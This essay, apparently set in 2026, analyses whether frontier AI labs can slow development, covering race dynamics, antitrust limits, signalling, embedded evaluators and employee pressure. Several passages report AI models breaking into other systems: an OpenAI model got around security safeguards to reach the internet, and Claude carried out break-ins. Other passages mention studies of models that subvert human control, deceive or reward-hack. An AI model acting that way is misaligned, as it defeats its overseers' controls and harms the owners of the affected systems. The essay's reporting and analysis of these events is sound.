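Carlsmith thinks people too readily compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. He imagines a country that faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Beating a rival that is rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, but rushing when the rival is holding back raises it from 10% to 50%. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, which makes their beliefs about each other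 very important.

### The pull of protecting a lead

The difference between 50% and 60% in Carlsmith's example comes from one country believing that it is the safer developer. Every competitor can believe this of itself, though they can't all be right. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each company may conclude it should keep going because it is more careful than the others.

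Another reason Amodei wants to lead is that he believes Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and concedes in a footnote to his November essay that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that a company that can set a good example from second place doesn't need to push the frontier forward.

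A company in the lead can also keep finding reasons to put off slowing down. If research becomes twice as fast, a three-month lead covers as much progress as six months did before, so the lead looks more valuable just as the danger grows. Each month, the company can decide that the next month will be a better time to slow down. Sometimes it will be right, because safety researchers may learn more from more capable models, but the lead doesn't improve safety if the company never uses it to slow down.

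Leading companies may also prefer rules that preserve their lead. If every developer has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the gaps between them stay roughly the same. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop while the others catch up. In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company already in front has an obvious interest in that kind of pacing.

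In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In September, New York legislator Alex Bores complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A rule can help the leading company and still make everyone safer, so an accusation of self-interest doesn't settle whether the rule is good. A company's support would be more convincing if the rule let rivals catch up.

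### How much of a lead should a company spend?

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts four plans by how much political will they require. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives safety researchers about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C depends on the leading company, which uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety and then hands work over to AI systems, quickly and perhaps crudely. In Plan D, the company's leaders give little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

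Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the two-month minimum for Plan C. A company with a three-month lead would have to give up at least two-thirds of it to meet that minimum. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists the assumptions behind a Plan C scenario, including that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. No developer has yet slowed down for that long.

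In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a very different use of a lead. Under Howard's (2026) rule, the company with the top-ranked model may not use that model to work on frontier AI, but everyone else may. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard would rather spread the technology as widely as possible than slow it down, but he thinks a leading company that calls for a slowdown should start by restricting its own use of its best model.

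The rule would prevent a leader from using its best model to extend its lead, which is the part of the feedback loop that most worries people about a single powerful company. But it wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. Rivals a few months behind would suddenly have a better research tool than their own, and one of them would probably overtake the leader. The rule would then apply to the new leader, and the old one could go back to using the best model available. A company could also avoid the restriction by keeping its strongest model secret and letting a rival rank first.

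The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait would slow frontier progress more reliably because it would apply to every company. Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles a short version of Howard's rule, but Howard wants competitors to have the better tool for as long as the leader stays ahead.

### What makes slowing down cheaper

Some safety work improves the product. A model that cheats on its tasks or hides its mistakes is less useful to customers, so a company that spends weeks fixing this may recover some of the cost through sales. It may also prevent a serious incident that would drive customers away. But nobody has published figures on how much business a cautious developer gains or keeps. Customers are more likely to pay for fixing faults they encounter every day than for preventing a rare catastrophe.

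Security work can protect a company's lead. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals and has a 20% chance of losing that whole lead if someone steals its model, which makes its expected lead 7.2 months. If it stops for six weeks to improve security, its lead falls to 7.5 months, so the pause increases its expected lead only if it cuts the chance of theft below 4%. That is a demanding target, but the delay would be much easier to justify if research later made up most of the lost time, as Lifland expects in Anthropic's case.

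If developers coordinate and all stop for six weeks, none of them loses ground to the others, although all of them may earn less for a while. An agreement among US companies alone would prevent most of the ground they could lose to each other, but Chinese developers could still gain on them. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the reason the United States couldn't pause, and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". With a lead of 6 to 12 months, however, US companies could all stop for six weeks and stay ahead.

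### What antitrust law allows

A company can slow down alone with little legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead points out that a company acting alone has made no agreement. Slowing down alone is therefore the safest option legally, but its effect is also the most limited by the company's lead over its rivals.

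If competitors agree to pause, a court might treat the pause as an agreement to restrict output. Courts usually condemn such agreements "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Under the more lenient "rule of reason", a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harms, but it might still reject safety as a justification. The Supreme Court did so when an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm far more people than a badly designed building, but that argument is untested.

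A joint pause is more effective if companies promise to stop, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but these steps are also good evidence of an agreement, which strengthens the legal case against the pause. Felstead thinks it would be more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would test models and order pauses. But one company's failed test could still stop another company's work, so the contracts might function as a joint restriction anyway.

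A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't. In September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The claim is unproven, but companies may avoid even lawful cooperation for fear of similar suits.

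Companies also have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. Amato (2026), in *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, explains that under President Biden the two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), withdrew their guidelines on such cooperation without replacing them. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Both could be right if cautious lawyers are refusing to approve work that the law permits.

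AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust protection (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

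Suspicion of an antitrust exemption is understandable, because one broad enough to cover any slowdown could also protect a cartel that agrees to delay better products and charge more for old ones. Felstead opposes a general exemption for this reason and wants a narrow one with conditions. He thinks it would be cleaner still for Congress to require developers to stop when their models crossed specified danger thresholds, because companies that stopped would be obeying the law and nobody could plausibly accuse them of conspiring.

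## What does one company's slowdown tell rivals, governments and investors?

A company that can't legally agree on a pause with its competitors can still slow down publicly and hope they follow. Whether they do depends partly on what they think the slowdown means. Governments and investors have to interpret it too, and each has reasons to doubt the company's explanation.

### When an action is informative

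In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why some actions are more convincing than words. In his model, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones are worth 2, but employers can't tell which applicants are which. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but *y* units of it cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one only *y*/2.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, so only the more productive worker gains by studying, and employers can trust the diploma. If they required only 0.8 units, both workers would study and the diploma would be uninformative. A signal works only if people would lose more than they gain by sending it falsely.

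The same reasoning applies to a slowdown. Suppose each week of it loses a company $30 million of business. A careful company values the week's safety work at $20 million, so its net loss is $10 million a week. A careless company sees no value in the safety work, so it loses the full $30 million. If a reputation for care is worth $120 million to either company in customers, recruits and official goodwill, the careless company will slow down for up to four weeks to get it, and the careful company will slow down for up to 12. A six-week slowdown is then good evidence that a company is careful, but a three-week slowdown is no evidence, because a careless company would do the same.

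Outsiders don't know these amounts for any real company, so they can't say how long a slowdown must last to show that the company is sincere. Even a costly slowdown shows only sincerity, and the company may still be wrong about the danger.

### Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, 11 days after its stock market debut. AP reported that the share sale had raised a record $81 billion. The week before the announcement, the shares had dipped below their initial price of $83. On the morning of the announcement, they rose about 8% to $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives a closing price of $102.32, although the article appeared before the market closed.

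A slowdown is a weaker signal that a company is careful if investors reward it. In the example, suppose their approval adds $100 million to the value of seeming careful. The careless company would now slow down for up to seven weeks, so a six-week delay would no longer distinguish the careful company from the careless one. The real reward may have been much larger. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and 8% of that is about $77 billion, far more than the company could plausibly lose in sales over six weeks.

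One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. A rise of 8% to $98.85 means the shares had closed at about $91.50, so they had already risen at least 10% from their low before Amodei published anything. Investors may also have been relieved that he denied any security incident after a weekend of rumours about broken encryption. Or they may have expected Anthropic to make up most of the lost time, as Lifland does, and so seen the delay as a minor setback rather than a prudent decision.

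The test of sincerity is the cost Amodei expected, and he couldn't have been sure that investors would approve. But he took less risk than he would have a month earlier, because Anthropic already had the $81 billion. The next company to announce a short delay will know how the market treated this one, so its announcement will be weaker evidence of its motives. That knowledge is probably good for safety, though, since companies will slow down more readily if they don't expect investors to punish them.

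A Reuters report in The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's 14-day waiting period with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. A company that adopted the longer wait on its own would send a much stronger signal.

### Was the June call an advertisement?

People had better reason to suspect advertising in June, when Anthropic called for an option to pause frontier development. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company had completed a $65 billion funding round in late May and filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares. It made the call on 4 June and released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

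The Fudan researchers argue that Anthropic's evidence of danger also demonstrated its technical lead, something investors would want to see. They call the company's reputation for safety an important source of its high valuation. Sam Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing". The analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or gain time to catch up.

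By Spence's test, the June call was uninformative whatever Anthropic's motives were. Anthropic expected to slow down only if its rivals verifiably did too, and either a sincere company or one interested only in publicity could have published the same essay. The timing therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is better evidence about its character. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government then stopped using its technology and designated it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The Fudan researchers treat this dispute as branding too, but the size of the expected loss makes that explanation less plausible. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give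 up money for a principle, but not whether it would give up its place at the frontier.

By November, critics were publicly challenging Anthropic's reputation for safety. Nolan reports that on the day of the company's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company facing such criticism gains more from looking careful, which is another reason to discount the November signal somewhat.

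### What rivals may conclude

A rival may take a slowdown as a warning about its own models. This happened in July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its records and find break-ins by Claude. The disclosure was useful because it showed Anthropic what to look for, and would have been just as useful if OpenAI had not paused any work.

A slowdown can also invite rivals to match it. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they wanted these limits to evolve over time and proposed shared safety standards. Neither Lotz nor the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which also covered both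 statements, mentions any promise by OpenAI to match Anthropic's delay or its waiting period.

OpenAI revealed that in September it had delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) adds that the pause also covered evaluations and that OpenAI said it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI apparently didn't publicise the pause for about two months, so it couldn't have encouraged anyone else to join in during that time. Yicai also quotes OpenAI as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it. That may be sincere, but any company could say it without slowing down.

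The most worrying possibility is that a rival concludes the company has found something worth racing for. The encryption rumours show how quickly people can come to believe this. Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, but a company that had made a valuable discovery would have reason to keep quiet about it. Less than four weeks earlier, AP (2026) had reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year before. A competitor who considered the delay alongside that finding could easily decide to speed up.

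No developer is known to have sped up because another paused, but one that did probably wouldn't announce it. The Fudan researchers note that Google and Meta launched AI products in the same week as Anthropic's June call. The timing is weak evidence of how they reacted to the call, because companies usually plan launches well in advance.

### Does good practice spread?

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a theory of how one company's example can change an industry. It relies partly on recruits telling other companies why they chose Anthropic. Amodei says in his November essay that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

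Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. By Spence's reasoning, a stated reason is weak evidence because applicants can give it whether or not it is true. Turning down a higher salary elsewhere would be stronger evidence.

The clearest test so far is Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators with employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Altman made the same pledge on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay came out. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks their terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge, so Anthropic's example may not have been the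 main reason OpenAI signed them.

OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training, as Heath reported, and Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning too. OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity, the measure on which Pachocki wants to base pretraining limits, and Amodei credited the company with the idea. These cases support Amodei's view that developers copy each other, but weaken the argument that Anthropic has to be in the lead for this to happen.

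Companies have been quickest to follow with statements of support. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, recalls that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman thought shifting focus to safety would be worth the trade-off because it would maintain confidence in US companies.

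No rival is known to have copied the waiting period, though Anthropic announced it only at the end of November. Companies will find it harder to agree on a common rule than to express similar views. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

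### Two lessons for governments

Amodei wants lawmakers to see Anthropic's measures as a first draft of regulation. He describes them as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", and they show that a company can delay a training run without collapsing. But an official who dislikes regulation could conclude that companies already restrain themselves and need no law.

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a good answer to that official. Amodei, who runs one of the leading developers, thinks the longer wait is right for the industry but won't impose it on Anthropic alone. Competition may be preventing even willing companies from slowing down as much as they should, or Anthropic may want credit for a weak measure. In either case, the law would have to require the longer wait.

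The US government seemed unpersuaded at first. Two days before Anthropic's June essay, the White House issued an executive order favouring voluntary partnerships over mandatory approval. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that Anthropic wanted the state to protect its market position. Parekh writes that after Amodei's September essay, Washington called the idea a hoax.

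A company that warns about its own technology also risks prompting the government to restrict it. On 12 June, eight days after Anthropic's call, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models. The Fudan researchers suggest, apparently in jest, that President Trump and his commerce secretary may have read the call closely and acted on it. They offer no evidence, and officials were concerned about a specific flaw. Still, a developer that expects such orders has a reason to stay quiet about danger, which makes its warnings slightly more credible.

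### What might China conclude?

One reason Lifland wants an early US pause is to "signal seriousness to China" before the two countries negotiate. This is a sound use of Spence's idea, because pausing first would give up part of the US lead, and a country that only wanted its competitor to slow down would be unlikely to do that. It would ask for a treaty and keep working in the meantime.

Anthropic's six-week delay barely reduces the American lead over China as long as another US company is close behind Anthropic. The delay therefore gives China little chance to catch up, but also little evidence that the United States is serious about slowing down. A pause by all the leading US companies would be stronger evidence, but it would also give China more of a chance to catch up.

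Chinese readers have other reasons for doubt. Amodei wants cooperation with China on safety but also tighter export controls on advanced chips, so an official in Beijing could see the call to slow down as part of an effort to hold China back. The Fudan researchers find Anthropic's call for a global pause less persuasive because of a *Financial Times* report that the company had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help the agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

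They were writing in June about a proposal for which Anthropic had given up nothing. Yicai's short report in December was much more neutral, describing the pretraining delay, the staff transfers and OpenAI's competitive losses without suggesting an ulterior motive. Two publications aren't enough to show what the Chinese government thinks, but the contrast is what Spence's theory would predict once companies start making sacrifices to back up what they say.

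### Why outsiders must be able to check

All of this assumes the slowdown is real. If a company can announce one and secretly continue the research, the announcement costs nothing and careless companies will make it too. In the earlier example, a false claim would gain $120 million. If exposure would cost the company $600 million, lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Employees who might talk raise that chance, and outside evaluators can raise it further.

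The Fudan researchers explain that checking from a distance is difficult because, while inspectors can count missile silos, a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and better algorithms leave no visible trace. Testing the finished product doesn't help much either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, long before release, and depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. A slowdown is also a matter of procedure, and testing a model wouldn't show whether researchers had waited 14 days before using it.

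### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gives six METR employees equipment, office space and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

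METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. In the autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

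This arrangement gives readers a trustworthy verdict, but they can't always check it. Anthropic names computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and those are the records that would prove a slowdown. The public would have to rely on METR's word. That may be good enough, since a statement that a training run had not started would reveal almost nothing useful to competitors.

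Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. If a slowdown lasted only a few weeks, a delayed report might not confirm it until it was over.

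OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods. If the periods are long enough, these rules could ease Karpf's worry that evaluators will go easy on a company they hope to join.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against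 users.

Transluce plans to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Could they confirm a slowdown?

| Evaluator | Time on site | Main subject | Could it confirm a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Since at least October | Risk, including how far AI speeds up research | Probably for a delayed training run; less surely for a waiting period |
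| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models subvert human control | Only by chance |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of alignment tests | Unlikely |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Alignment, safeguards or monitoring | Not an announced aim |

METR is well placed to confirm that Anthropic has not started pretraining its next model. A frontier run occupies a very large number of chips for weeks, which would be difficult to hide from people in the same offices. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

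The 14-day waiting period is harder to check, because it forbids only one use of the new model. An evaluator would need logs of every person and agent that used the model, and would have to work out what each job was for. They would also need to look for indirect use, such as a capabilities researcher training on data the new model had produced for a safety team. METR has seen Anthropic's data on AI usage, but totals don't show what the AI was used for. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models during the autumn assessment.

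Anthropic could make its promise much easier to verify by blocking its capabilities teams' accounts from a new model for 14 days and letting METR inspect the block. METR would still have to look for work that other teams did for the capabilities teams, but it would no longer need to judge the purpose of every job. Anthropic could also agree in advance to let METR publish a plain, unredacted answer on whether it kept the promise.

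## Do employees push companies towards slowing down or away from it?

A company's staff have to carry out a slowdown, and they could refuse. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and other developers would gladly hire most of them. Outside evaluators may be able to confirm that a company has slowed down, but staff know things that outsiders can't see, such as whether a training run has really stopped.

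The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of using such power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A believable threat of exit strengthens voice because managers listen more closely to people who might leave, but those who do leave can no longer argue from inside. Hirschman worried about organisations whose most demanding members leave first, because those members would also have complained the loudest.

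Employees can push a company towards slowing down or away from it, either by speaking up or by leaving. For example, a researcher might threaten to leave because they think the company is moving too fast, or because they think a pause would ruin it.

### The letter of July 2026

Employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison recorded 1,324 within a week. A copy of the launch-day list preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously.

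The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control them. They write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't call for a slowdown now or ask anything of their own employers.

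On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company had signed:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These percentages are rough, and the order of the companies is more believable than the exact figures. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists the company as their employer, which can include contractors, people who have since left, and sales or legal staff. If only a third of the people listed under OpenAI did technical work, and all its signatures came from them, 10% of them would have signed. Trask also labelled the last row "Google / DeepMind", though Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people.

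Many senior people signed the letter, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. An employee takes little risk by signing something the chief executive has signed, so the letter is weak evidence that staff would oppose management over a slowdown.

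The signatories also want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who writes as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Both could sign because the letter was only a request for preparation, but an actual slowdown might well divide them. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

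Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a 90% one, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in this way about whether it would collapse. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks", because the public would take it to mean models escaping from tests, while many signatories had extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks the ambiguity was necessary to get so many signatures.

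Soares is right that the letter understates what many signatories fear. Its bigger weakness as a means of pressure is that no signatory promised to act if their employer carried on at full speed. It may still have made slowing down easier to discuss. According to Axios, Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, although the Hugging Face attack had given him a separate reason to do so.

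### Resignations and warnings in the autumn

Some employees have resigned. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February, for varying reasons. Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew the most attention. He had spent three years pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. According to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and left the industry.

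Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon quit after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his fear more believable, but it isn't evidence of misconduct. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that pressure to race would eventually force the company to cut corners, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

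Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the researcher who quit, but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees the two men as reacting differently to the same trap, in which everyone believes the danger is real but doubts they can stop alone.

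Amodei published his first pacing essay four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, so Amodei almost certainly saw it. But he gave other reasons for slowing down, and the essay is so long that he had probably begun it before Coxon resigned.

David Robinson quit OpenAI in early October after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. His criticism fits the company's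 August pause, which came only after its models had broken into another company.

By November the worry had spread well beyond the people who quit. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also feared executives would put profits first. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the sources don't show how common each view was.

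One proposal in these debates was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That wouldn't slow research, since the models could still help build their successors. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills something similar: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

The most forceful action by employees so far came in November 2023, and it didn't favour caution. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2024) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a board member, had led the push to remove him. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job running a new AI group, and most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 soon signed, including Sutskever. By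 Wednesday, Altman was due to return with most of the board replaced.

The employees had several motives, and nobody can say how much each one mattered. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had never given them a detailed reason for dismissing him. In their letter, they complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Some later told Business Insider that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft and that colleagues had called around late at night to collect signatures. Helen Toner, a former board member who had voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that staff were told the company would collapse if Altman didn't return.

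Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. An employee who had waited years to sell had a strong reason to sign the letter, whatever they thought of Altman. But this financial motive doesn't show that greed drove the revolt, because loyalty and fear of the company's collapse would also have led people to sign.

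The board hadn't proposed a slowdown, and Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive it appointed, said it hadn't removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The episode is indirect evidence about how staff would react to a pause, but it shows that employees can reverse a decision within days when they think it threatens their company. The episode also weakened the people who might have ordered a slowdown later. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's allies filled the board and that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI, got only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power after the company had pledged 20%.

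The employees who protested Altman's dismissal were not necessarily opposed to caution. Pachocki, for example, was one of three senior researchers who resigned in protest on the night of the dismissal. He returned with Altman, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, and by 2026 was arguing for limits on training.

### Why a paused company is easier to leave

Staff who stay at a frontier developer usually do so for pay, shares and interesting work, and a long pause can reduce all three.

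Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, because anyone who leaves forfeits them. If investors expect a pause to make the company lose its lead, the shares lose value and employees have less reason to stay. Vested shares do little to keep employees, since they can join a rival and still profit if their old company does well. Once a company is listed on the stock market, staff can also eventually sell their shares for cash.

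Rivals can also offer researchers large sums to leave. Altman complained in 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and Zhao, who became Meta's chief scientist, was among those who moved. A paused company could probably match a few such offers, but not hundreds.

The work itself may matter to employees as much as the money. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and few other employers can offer tools like that. A company that stops its staff from using its newest model removes one of the best reasons to work there, at least for a while.

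Some departures can lead to others. Suppose an employee's unvested shares are worth $2 million if most colleagues stay and $200,000 if most leave, and a rival offers a similar salary with new shares worth $1 million. The employee has a financial reason to stay only if they expect most colleagues to stay. A pause that lowers the $2 million figure to $1.5 million wouldn't make this employee leave, but it would make a colleague with a $1.6 million offer leave. If enough such people leave, the shares fall further and the $1 million offer becomes attractive too.

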